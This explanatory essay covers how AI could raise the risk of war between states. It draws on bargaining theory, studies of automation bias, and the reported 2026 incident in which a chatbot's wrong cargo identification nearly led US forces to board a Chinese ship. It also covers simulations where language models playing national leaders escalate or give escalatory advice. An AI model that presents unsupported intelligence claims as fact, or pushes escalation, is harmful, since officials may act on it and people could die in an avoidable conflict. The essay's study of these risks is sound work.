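# How AI may raise the risk of miscalculation and conflict between states

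## How a technology can raise the risk of war without failing or being misused

Artificial intelligence (AI) may change how likely states are to go to war. Armed forces and intelligence services use it to sift satellite images, recommend targets, defend and break into computer networks, and guide drones. These systems could malfunction, or someone could use them to commit crimes. Political scientists and AI governance researchers also study how AI could make war more likely even when every system works as its makers intended and no leader wants a war.

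A technology can raise the risk of war by changing the information leaders have, the time they have to act on it, and what they stand to gain or lose from each choice. Suppose a state buys satellites and image-analysis software to warn it of an attack, and the same equipment also reveals where a rival hides its missiles. The rival now has reason to fear losing those missiles at the start of a war, so in a crisis it may fire them sooner than it otherwise would have. Researchers call this structural risk, meaning risk that arises from how a technology changes the situation actors are in rather than from one actor's malice or one system's failure.

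Public attention has mostly gone to other risks, such as military AI turning on its operators. In May 2023 a US Air Force colonel described a simulation in which a drone, trained to destroy missile sites, attacked its own operator because the operator kept interfering. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) recounts that the story led to many reports about rogue military AI, and that the Air Force explained the next day that the colonel had been describing a thought experiment. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that worry about AI in nuclear decision-making has since reached the United Nations, summits between the United States and China, and the US Congress. It predicts that no AI system will start a nuclear war any time soon, but expresses less confidence that people won't.

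### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the idea of structural risk from AI in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), to correct how most analysts then sorted the dangers, as either misuse or accident. Misuse covered people who use AI unethically, especially with malicious intent, such as a forger who fakes a video to disrupt politics. Accident covered systems that behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe found both categories useful but argued that each directs attention to the last step in a chain of causes, and so to remedies that act on that step, such as ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous tools, and punishment of the guilty. A technology may contribute to harm much earlier in the chain, as railway timetables did in 1914 if the historians who count them among the causes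 of the First World War are right.

Giving the forger no motive, or the car company a more careful engineer, would make harm less likely. In the situations that concerned Zwetsloot and Dafoe, changing one person's conduct would barely reduce the risk, because anyone else in the same position would face the same pressures. They compare the problem to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event triggered the slide. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses the same test to define structural risks. These are harms that arise among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (the fit between what it pursues and what its makers want) or one system's safety controls. The researchers consider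 this a much bigger category than misuse or misalignment. They also think an AI developer is poorly placed to deal with it, since the remedies often require new norms or institutions, and their own plan concentrates on the other categories.

AI both shapes and is shaped by the situation that actors are in. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the first effect with nuclear deterrence. If AI let some states track missiles and submarines that had been safe, even a state with purely defensive aims might feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. AI would then have raised the risk of war even if the fighting involved no AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think this case deserves attention but leave open how plausible it is. Cyber operations could work in a similar way. If AI strengthened attackers more than defenders, states would have more reason to break into one another's networks in advance.

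The situation people work in can affect how they build and use AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Within a country, a regulator can relieve such pressure by binding every company at once, but states have no regulator above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought that the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained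 an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) gave the two directions plainer names: "AI risks with structural causes", such as the Uber crash, and "non-AI risks partly caused by AI", such as a nuclear war that starts because better data analysis exposed each side's launch sites. Kilian divides the risks similarly and adds feedback loops, in which each response worsens the condition that provoked it. In his main international example, China removed barriers between civilian research and its armed forces, which deepened American distrust. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, which created a black market and sped up Chinese chip-making. He traces such loops to trust, power and incentives, each of which can shift the other two.

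Almost every harm has structural causes if one looks far enough back, so calling a risk structural does little to distinguish it from others. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, accepts that the category is this broad. He thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, is structural in the way that climate change is. Kilian also grants that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. Clarke and Whittlestone respond that structure is a perspective one can take on any risk, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. One can instead ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, and how much changing them would reduce it. Clarke later went further in a comment under the post, saying that the term mostly adds confusing abstraction and that things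 go wrong through ill intent, incompetence or incentives, often in combination.

Krueger dislikes the word "accident" because he thinks it absolves people who should have known better. Rohin Shah, one of his readers, disagreed because people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. To him, "structural" sounds as though nobody in particular was at fault.

The term "structural risk" is too vague for anyone to count such risks or rank them as a group against accidents and misuse. The vagueness matters much less for a question about one specified outcome, such as whether a cautious leader who took office in the middle of a crisis would face the same pressure to shoot first as a reckless one. That question has an answer, even if the evidence to settle it is hard to find.

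### Stability and escalation

Strategic stability, a concept from nuclear strategy that was much later applied to AI, is a condition in which no nuclear-armed rival feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. It depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. For example, if two states cannot find each other's missile submarines, each gains little by firing first, however bitter their quarrel. The concept developed during a contest between two superpowers, and the *Introduction* to a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on emerging technologies (2026) points out that it applies less well when many more states are acquiring the relevant weapons.

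In a security dilemma, one state's defensive measures make another state less secure and prompt it to respond. For instance, if a state builds a missile shield over its cities, its rival may build more missiles to get through the shield.

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study from the American research institute RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Leaders often escalate on purpose, to win or to send a warning. Inadvertent escalation also comes from a deliberate act, but the state that acts does not expect its rival to see the act as crossing a line. A state might jam a satellite to disrupt an enemy's aircraft, unaware that the enemy also relies on that satellite for warning of a nuclear attack. Accidental escalation comes from an act that no leader ordered, as when a pilot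 strays over a border and bombs the wrong target.

Accidental and inadvertent escalation call for largely different remedies. RAND's analysts recommend clear rules of engagement, training and firm command to guard against accidental escalation. For inadvertent escalation, they recommend learning the enemy's thresholds and announcing one's own, as the United States did when it warned Saddam Hussein against using chemical weapons in the first Gulf War. More reliable machines would help with only part of the problem, because a targeting system that never misses can still hit something whose importance to the enemy the attacker did not understand.

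### Why states fight when a deal would cost less

Neither a security dilemma nor a tense crisis explains by itself why states fight. War takes lives and money, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement it finally produces. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats this as the central puzzle about war. He objects that people usually explain war by the lack of any authority above states to stop them from using force, or by the alarm that arming for defence causes among neighbours, without asking what prevented the two governments from striking a bargain.

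His model has two states, A and B, in dispute over something they can divide, such as a territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and B wins all of it with probability 1 − p. War costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, measured in the same units as the prize. A can therefore expect p − cA from fighting, and B can expect 1 − p − cB. A prefers any deal that gives it more than p − cA. B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 1 − p − cB, which means A gets less than p + cB. So both sides prefer a deal to war whenever A's share is between p − cA and p + cB. This bargaining range is cA + cB wide, so it always exists as long as war costs anything.

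If p = 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1 (these and later numbers are illustrative), A expects 0.5 from a war and B expects 0.3. Any agreement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the territory is better for both than fighting. In Fearon's example, two players can agree on how to split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so any split that gives each player at least $31 leaves both better off.

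The result rests on three assumptions that Fearon considers mild. The first is that some true probability of victory exists, even if neither side knows it. The second is that leaders do not like to gamble everything on a war, although he allows that Hitler may have been an exception. The third is that the states can divide the prize, or make up for an uneven division with money or concessions elsewhere. Some disputes look indivisible, such as the quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War. Even there, he suspects that domestic politics and convention ruled out a compromise, rather than the nature of the throne itself.

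Disagreement about the odds can remove the range of settlements both sides would accept. Suppose A believes it would win with probability 0.75, while B puts A's chances at 0.45. A now demands at least 0.65 of the territory and B concedes at most 0.55, so no deal is possible. Yet A's true chance of winning is still 0.6, and a settlement near that figure would still leave both sides better off than war. In general, the range disappears when the gap between the two estimates is larger than the combined costs of war, and here the gap is 0.30 while the costs are 0.20.

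| Illustrative case (costs of 0.1 each) | A's estimate of its chances | B's estimate of A's chances | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Deals that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both know the true odds | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| Both are overconfident | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.55 | none |
| Both learn more | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Only A corrects its error | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 to 0.55 |
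| A secretly gains a weapon that raises its true odds to 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.70 | none |

Better information can reopen the range. If both states learn enough to move their estimates to 0.65 and 0.55, they can settle again. It can be enough for A alone to discover its mistake. But accuracy helps only to the extent that it narrows the gap between the two estimates. In the secret weapon case, A is exactly right about its chances, and peace fails because B does not know what A knows. An AI system that gave one government an excellent forecast of a war could therefore make agreement harder, unless the other government came to share the forecast or had reason to believe it.

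Fearon argues that if A simply told B about the weapon, B would have reason to doubt it, because a bluffing state would make the same claim. Leaders know things about their forces and their willingness to fight that outsiders do not, and they can often get better terms by exaggerating. He concludes that a lack of information cannot be the whole cause of a war, and that the explanation must include whatever stops the two sides from disclosing it. Technology can add an obstacle to disclosure. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay that applies the theory to a period of very rapid AI progress, describes how a state with a technical lead may be unable to demonstrate it on a small scale without giving its rivals a chance to learn and respond.

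The same essay says that AI's net effect on private information is uncertain. Faster technical change would probably give each state more secrets, and more valuable ones. AI-assisted spying would expose some of them, while AI-assisted defence against spying would protect others. Software that both sides trusted might inspect arms, confirming one fact about a weapon without revealing the rest. The *Introduction* to the *Texas National Security Review* roundtable also notes that machine learning could help leaders pick out real signals in a crisis, and that new technologies could mislead them.

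Two governments can also draw different conclusions from the same facts. Fearon separates this from his strictly rational account, in which leaders with identical information would reach identical estimates. In practice, analysts have to guess how unfamiliar weapons and tactics will perform, and they have the most room to disagree about new weapons, which few people have seen in battle. The roundtable's *Introduction* describes users of new military technology swinging between irrational scepticism and overconfidence, and notes that the advanced weapons fired in the war in Ukraine have not performed as people predicted before it. In the model, it makes little difference whether a wrong estimate comes from secrecy or from poor judgement. Either can lead to miscalculation, meaning a choice based on a wrong estimate of a rival's intentions, strength or likely response.

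The costs of war matter as much as each side's estimate of the odds. If a technology cut the cost of war from 0.1 to 0.02 for each side, the range in the first example would shrink from 0.5–0.7 to 0.58–0.62. A disagreement of more than four percentage points about the odds would then be enough to eliminate the range. Fearon defines these costs relative to the value of what the parties hope to win, so increasing that value also narrows the range. He also describes a separate cause of war, the commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength against a rival. This can lead to war even when both sides agree about the odds.

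### Small changes in a yearly risk

A technology that works in these ways will usually make war somewhat more likely in each crisis rather than certain, but small increases add up over decades. If the chance of war in any one year is q, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in n years is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Raising q from 0.5% to 1% raises the chance of war over 30 years from about 14% to about 26%. Real years are not independent, since crises cluster and one government's fear can outlast the quarrel that caused it, so the calculation shows only the rough size of the effect.

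Nobody could observe such a doubling directly. If the yearly risk of nuclear war were 0.5%, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would be about 67%. At a yearly risk of 1%, it would still be about 45%, so the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is compatible with either figure. Finding out whether AI is raising the risk therefore requires studying the mechanisms one at a time.

When the yearly risk of war is low, a large increase also adds more risk than an equally large decrease removes. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* considers someone who has no idea how AI will affect the chance of nuclear war and thinks a tenfold decrease is as likely as a tenfold increase. Starting from 0.5% a year, the decrease would lower the 30-year risk from 14% to about 1.5%, while the increase would raise it to about 79%. The average of the two is 40%, so uncertainty about the direction of the effect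 would be alarming on its own. The tenfold figures are illustrative, though, and the argument is much weaker for smaller effects. If AI were equally likely to halve or double the yearly risk, the average would be about 17%.

Published estimates of the effect are scarce and informal. Rethink Priorities' research note *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* gives a guess that the pathways it describes make nuclear war over the next 30 years around 30% more likely. That would raise the illustrative 14% risk to about 18%, or the yearly risk from 0.5% to roughly 0.67%. The author describes the note as a sketch for future research and gives the number only to convey a current view.

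AI can raise or lower the yearly risk of war by changing any part of the decision environment. It can change the information each side has, and therefore what each believes about the other's strength, intentions and next move. It can change how much time leaders have to check a warning, consult one another and make an offer, a factor the bargaining model leaves out. It can also change incentives, including what a state expects to gain or lose from a war and what it stands to lose by waiting.

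## How commanders and officials use advice from AI systems

A leader in a crisis rarely sees the raw evidence about a rival. Analysts, staff officers and commanders pass it upwards, each choosing what to keep, shorten and stress. Armed forces now hand part of this work to decision-support systems, software that sorts information or recommends actions while a human decides. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks courses of action. They argue that such software has largely escaped scrutiny because policymakers wrongly assume that it leaves people in charge.

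Human control is a safeguard only if the person in control can tell good advice from bad. That person may act on a false claim about a rival if they trust the software too much, or dismiss a true one if they trust it too little. Similarly, in Fearon's bargaining model, a government must believe an accurate estimate of the odds of war for it to help.

### From a cargo manifest to a boarding party

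In spring 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear weapons components. CNN reported this, citing four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Pentagon has not commented.

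Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China with false intel* reports that an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated the report as accurate. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at it more closely, discovered that its contents came from a chatbot, and called off the operation.

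The chatbot's mistake was a technical failure, but it spread so far because of how people used the answer. At each step between evidence and decision, software can save people work by removing something they could otherwise have checked.

| What the software does | Example | What the next person can no longer easily check |
|---|---|---|
| Selects | Picks 20 satellite images out of 10,000 | What the other images showed |
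| Summarises | Condenses several reports into a paragraph | Whether each report supports the conclusion, and whether they all rest on one source |
| Ranks | Lists targets or courses of action in order | Why an option came low, and whether a better one is missing |
| Recommends | Proposes one action, with a level of confidence | Whether the system earned that confidence in similar conditions |

The chatbot in the ship case selected and summarised intelligence in one step, so a commander could not see which piece, if any, supported the claim about nuclear components. The report was also formatted like any other, so its appearance gave no clue that the claim might be unsupported. Officials stopped the boarding by tracing the claim to its origin, which earlier readers could perhaps have done too. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that nobody has disclosed what checks the report had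 undergone by then, or what the ship was really carrying. The article's title repeats one source's opinion. A boarding would very likely have caused a diplomatic crisis, but how China would have responded is a guess.

CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before. How often such errors occur is unknown, and the reported cases may be unrepresentative because the press can't report errors that nobody notices.

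Checking becomes harder as output grows. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) contrasts a human-led process that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates fifty a day. The figures are illustrative, but at fifty a day an officer working eight hours would have less than ten minutes for each. There may also be fewer officers to do the checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes how 20 people in an American army corps, using the targeting software Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US forces later used Maven against Iran. A smaller team is cheaper and faster, but it has fewer people who might notice that something looks wrong.

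### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to an error of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as the analyst did when passing on the chatbot's conclusion. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. A radar operator might overlook an approaching aircraft because the software had not flagged it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

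Much of the research on automation bias goes back to an experiment that the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Volunteers in a simulated flight task had to watch instruments and respond to events. Some had a computer aid that also monitored the instruments and was usually, but not always, right. When the aid did not flag an event, its users often missed it, and they did so more often than volunteers with no aid. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, users often followed it, even though their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. These volunteers had all the information they needed to catch the mistake, unlike the commanders in the ship case.

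In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues review two explanations for why people defer to machines. The first is that people save mental effort where they can, and a ready-made answer lets them skip deliberating. The second is that deferring can protect them from guilt, since they can share the blame with the system or with whoever approved its use.

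Greater accuracy can worsen automation bias, because people who rarely find mistakes in a machine's output have little reason to keep checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

If human reviewers check an AI system less carefully as it improves, the improvement may do little to reduce the number of mistakes that get through. If a system is right in a share a of cases, and its reviewer catches a share c of its mistakes, then mistakes get through in a share (1 − a)(1 − c) of cases. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and its reviewer catches 80% of its mistakes. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong and 20 of those get through. Engineers then improve the system until it is right 98% of the time, but the reviewer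 relaxes and catches only 10% of its mistakes. Now 20 recommendations are wrong and 18 get through. The system makes one-fifth as many mistakes, but the process is hardly any safer. If the reviewer had caught 90% of mistakes at the start, the number getting through would have risen from 10 to 18, and the process would have become more dangerous after the system improved.

The remaining mistakes may also come during crises, when they would do the most harm, because AI systems learn from past data and a crisis between major powers is unusual. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that developers would have to use simulated data to train software that detects nuclear attacks, because there is no large set of real attacks. A reviewer who had seen such a system perform well for years in peacetime would have learned little about how it would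 perform in a crisis.

### Identifying aircraft with good and bad advice

In an experiment run in 2022 and published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries use such advice. The samples were nationally representative in seven countries but covered only urban adults in China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. They then received advice and could change their answer.

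Over-reliance followed a pattern that Horowitz and Kahn liken to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. Participants with the least AI background leaned slightly towards rejecting the algorithm. Those with a little more tended to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. However, few participants had much technical knowledge, and only 25 of the 9,000 correctly answered both questions that tested it.

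In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited all 529 students on a compulsory international relations course, offered a tiny amount of course credit, and received 236 complete responses. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They thought the cadets might be more biased than this group, because the pressure to act fast could teach officers to defer to machines, or less biased, because military training could teach them to question what they see.

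Each participant did five practice rounds with feedback, then five easier rounds and five harder ones, with seven or ten seconds to look at each aircraft. In the harder rounds, one of the three identifying features could be completely hidden. The advice came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and the researchers told participants that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. They also randomised whether the advice was right. In a ninth condition, the control, participants received no advice.

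| Result | Public (702 people) | West Point (236 cadets) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer after advice (summary of each sample) | 23% | 14% |
| Changed answer after advice (comparison of conditions) | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of changing to a wrong answer when AI advice was wrong, easier rounds | 18.2% | 8.3% |
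| Did not change to a correct answer on AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Kahn and colleagues report two inconsistent sets of figures for how often people changed their answers, but in both, cadets changed theirs about 60% as often as the public. Cadets were also less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong AI advice, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex.

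The public's practice score of 52% complicates the comparison because, with two possible answers, it is about what a person would get by guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a source that has supposedly been tested extensively, so following it is not necessarily a bias, even when the advice is wrong. The adjustment for practice scores partly answers this objection, and practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice.

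Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, but their figures of about 45% do not support this. The experiment had 702 participants with five easier rounds each, and four of its nine conditions included AI advice, so about 1,560 easier rounds should have had AI advice. The researchers counted 1,592, so they seem to have included every such round, even when the participant already had the right answer and no reason to change it. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate participants' distrust of the system from confidence in their own first answers. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about automation bias than about aversion.

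Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they were told testing was still going on. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI system made no significant difference to them. The public barely responded to the information about testing. The researchers had randomised which advice was right, so the adviser described as tested was no more accurate than the other, and the cadets had no way to verify the claim about its reliability. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It is sensible to prefer an adviser that has passed its tests, but in a real armed force the safety of this habit would depend on how good the testing was.

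The survey, which took about 12 minutes, can show how future officers treat one piece of advice about one picture when they can see most of the evidence themselves and mistakes have no consequences. It did not measure errors of omission, because nobody could revise an answer without first receiving advice. It also cannot show how people behave after months of working with a system that is nearly always right, which is when the findings on accuracy suggest over-reliance would develop. The cadets had no superior waiting for an answer and no rival to worry about. It is also unclear whether training explains their results, since they differed from the public in other ways and took the survey three years after the public did. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, Horowitz said the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the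 average military right now".

### When soldiers discount the machine

Experiments closer to combat have found little sign of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a realistic replica of a targeting system. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. In what appears to be the same research, Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross found that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky complains that legal scholars have repeated the claim about automation bias so often that it may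 become conventional wisdom before anyone has tested it properly, though he urges caution about a single study.

Dobos and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops. The cadets used a mouse to control a remote gun and had to decide whether to shoot. Some films carried labels, like those of image-recognition software, that named objects correctly or incorrectly. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether cadets chose correctly, but the object the stranger carried often did. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and the researchers had warned the cadets that labels might be wrong. The researchers suggest that people may simply prefer to rely on what they can see for themselves.

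This may explain why the experiments and the ship case suggest different conclusions. The Australian cadets could watch the stranger's hands, and the Israeli participants knew when a recommendation came from a machine. The commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship could not see the cargo, and apparently did not know that a chatbot had identified it. Algorithm aversion can't make people more cautious if they don't know an algorithm is involved. A rule requiring every intelligence report to state which claims came from AI, and to link each one to its source, would have given those commanders a reason to doubt the identification.

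Such a rule might lead officers to dismiss sound analysis because of its label. The Israeli experiments suggest that explanations would reduce this effect, but an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. Better designs prompt users to verify the output independently. For example, officers could record their own judgement before they see the machine's, as in the aircraft experiments.

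Identifying a plane or approving a strike is also a much narrower task than advising a president during a crisis. *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, found that all eight language models tested gave more escalatory advice to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. None of the experiments above tested whether officials would follow such advice. A suitable test would give officers the same crisis, randomly assign them escalatory AI advice, restrained AI advice or no advice, and compare their choices. Officers who reject an AI's mistake about an aircraft's identity, which is a matter of fact, might be easier to sway on a judgment such as whether to blockade a port.

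### Patriot in 2003 and the *Vincennes* in 1988

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed the three people on board. The Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an incoming anti-radar missile, and the battery's crew had very little time to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed as well. Writers on automation often cite the Tornado case as an example of people trusting a machine too much.

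A Pentagon advisory panel found that the Patriot missile system's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust its software. Kahn and colleagues distinguish automation bias in an individual from a standing procedure of trusting an algorithm too much, which they regard as a decision by senior commanders. The Patriot case is at least partly an example of the second. They apply a similar distinction to Israel's use of Lavender, a system that suggested people in Gaza as targets. Early press accounts described operators who approved its suggestions within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those accounts were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. Training operators to be more sceptical would do little to reduce an error rate that their superiors had already approved.

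On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

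The crew of the *Vincennes* may have misread their data rather than distrusted it. The ship's recordings showed a plane that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew reported a descending fighter. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the navy's investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read their data. A crew that distrusts a correct reading may need proof that the system is reliable, while one that misreads it needs a clearer display or someone whose job is to question the prevailing interpretation.

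The two cases are evidence against any general rule about how much to trust machines. Trusting the computer more might have saved 290 people in 1988, while trusting it contributed to three deaths in 2003. The cases don't show whether people more often trust computers too little or too much, because both became famous for ending in disaster.

### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Horowitz argues that people may typically trust a technology too much at first and too little later. A new technology often goes through a period of hype, when people believe it works better than it does. They stop looking for errors, and automation bias causes accidents. As the technology improves, opinion can lag behind and produce a "trust gap", in which the system works better than people believe. The goal is calibration, where expectations match performance. On this view, the same warning software could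 raise the risk of war in its first years and reduce it later.

Overconfidence matters most where a mistake would be catastrophic. Horowitz worries that an officer in the position of Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 judged a Soviet warning of American missiles to be false, might leave that judgement to the machine. He also gives reasons to expect caution. Armed forces want their equipment to work and test it strictly, and leaders generally want to keep decisions about escalation in their own hands. The ship case shows how a tool can come into use without this caution, because an analyst can consult a chatbot without anyone treating it as a new weapon that needs years of testing.

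To tell which period an armed force is in, researchers would have to measure both how well a system works and how well its users think it works, on the same task and in realistic conditions. Surveys of attitudes cover only the second part. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by about 7 percentage points, while members of the public agreed by about 27. Without knowing how accurate the AI in question is, it is impossible to tell which group was closer to the truth. Adoption figures are even less informative. TechRadar reports the Pentagon's announcement that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used its chatbot platform within five months, but this figure does not show how many of them believed the answers.

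Records of how people respond to right and wrong advice would be more useful. Suppose, for illustration, that a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 900 turn out to be right.

| State of trust | Right advice accepted (of 900) | Wrong advice accepted (of 100) | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 891 | 90 | 98% |
| Distrust | 540 | 20 | 56% |
| Calibration | 855 | 20 | 88% |

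Users who accept 98% of the advice from a system that is right 90% of the time trust it too much. But an acceptance rate near 90% would not prove that their trust was well placed, because they might be accepting right and wrong advice equally often. An armed force could test whether its officers can tell the difference by planting errors in the advice during exercises and counting how many they catch. It could also record near misses and correct warnings that officers overruled. In war, officers often learn late or never whether the advice was right, especially when a strike destroys the evidence.

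Different parts of one armed force may well make opposite errors at the same time. Analysts may trust a chatbot too much while gunners ignore a sound targeting aid, and training aimed at one error may not correct the other. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, which about sixty countries have endorsed, asks states to train personnel in ways that reduce automation bias, but the sections that Kahn and colleagues discuss contain no matching provision on aversion to automation. Well-calibrated trust can also become outdated if a supplier replaces the model behind a familiar screen, because officers may trust the new version as much as they learned to trust the old one.

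## What language models do when they play national leaders in a crisis

An official in a crisis can ask a large language model, an AI system trained on text to produce text, what to do. Researchers can't test such advice in a real nuclear crisis, so they have models play national leaders in simulated ones. In these studies, a model "chooses" an action by naming it in its output, which does not imply that it wants anything. No human decides whether to act on the model's output, so the simulations don't show whether officials would follow the same advice.

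### How a simulated crisis works

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, built a simulation that later researchers have copied and criticised. Eight AI agents each led an invented nation, loosely modelled on a real one, with its own history, goals, economy and armed forces. Some nations wanted to change the world order and others to preserve it. In each simulation, one language model controlled all eight.

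Each simulation lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. On each turn, a program sent every agent a description of the world, recent events and a menu of 27 actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The agent wrote up to 250 words of private reasoning, then chose up to three actions and sent any number of messages. All the nations acted at once. A separate language model summarised the consequences, and the summary became part of the next day's instructions. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no incident.

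Rivera and colleagues sorted the actions into six classes of severity, numbered 1 to 6, and gave each action in class x a score of 2ˣ − 4.

| Class of action | Points |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

A nation that offered peace talks, held one threatening exercise and took one step of non-violent escalation would score −2 + 4 + 12 = 14 for the day. Five acts of non-violent escalation add as much to the score as one nuclear strike, so a high score can reflect frequent small provocations rather than a rare catastrophe. In the simulations that began without an incident, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 points but never chose a violent action.

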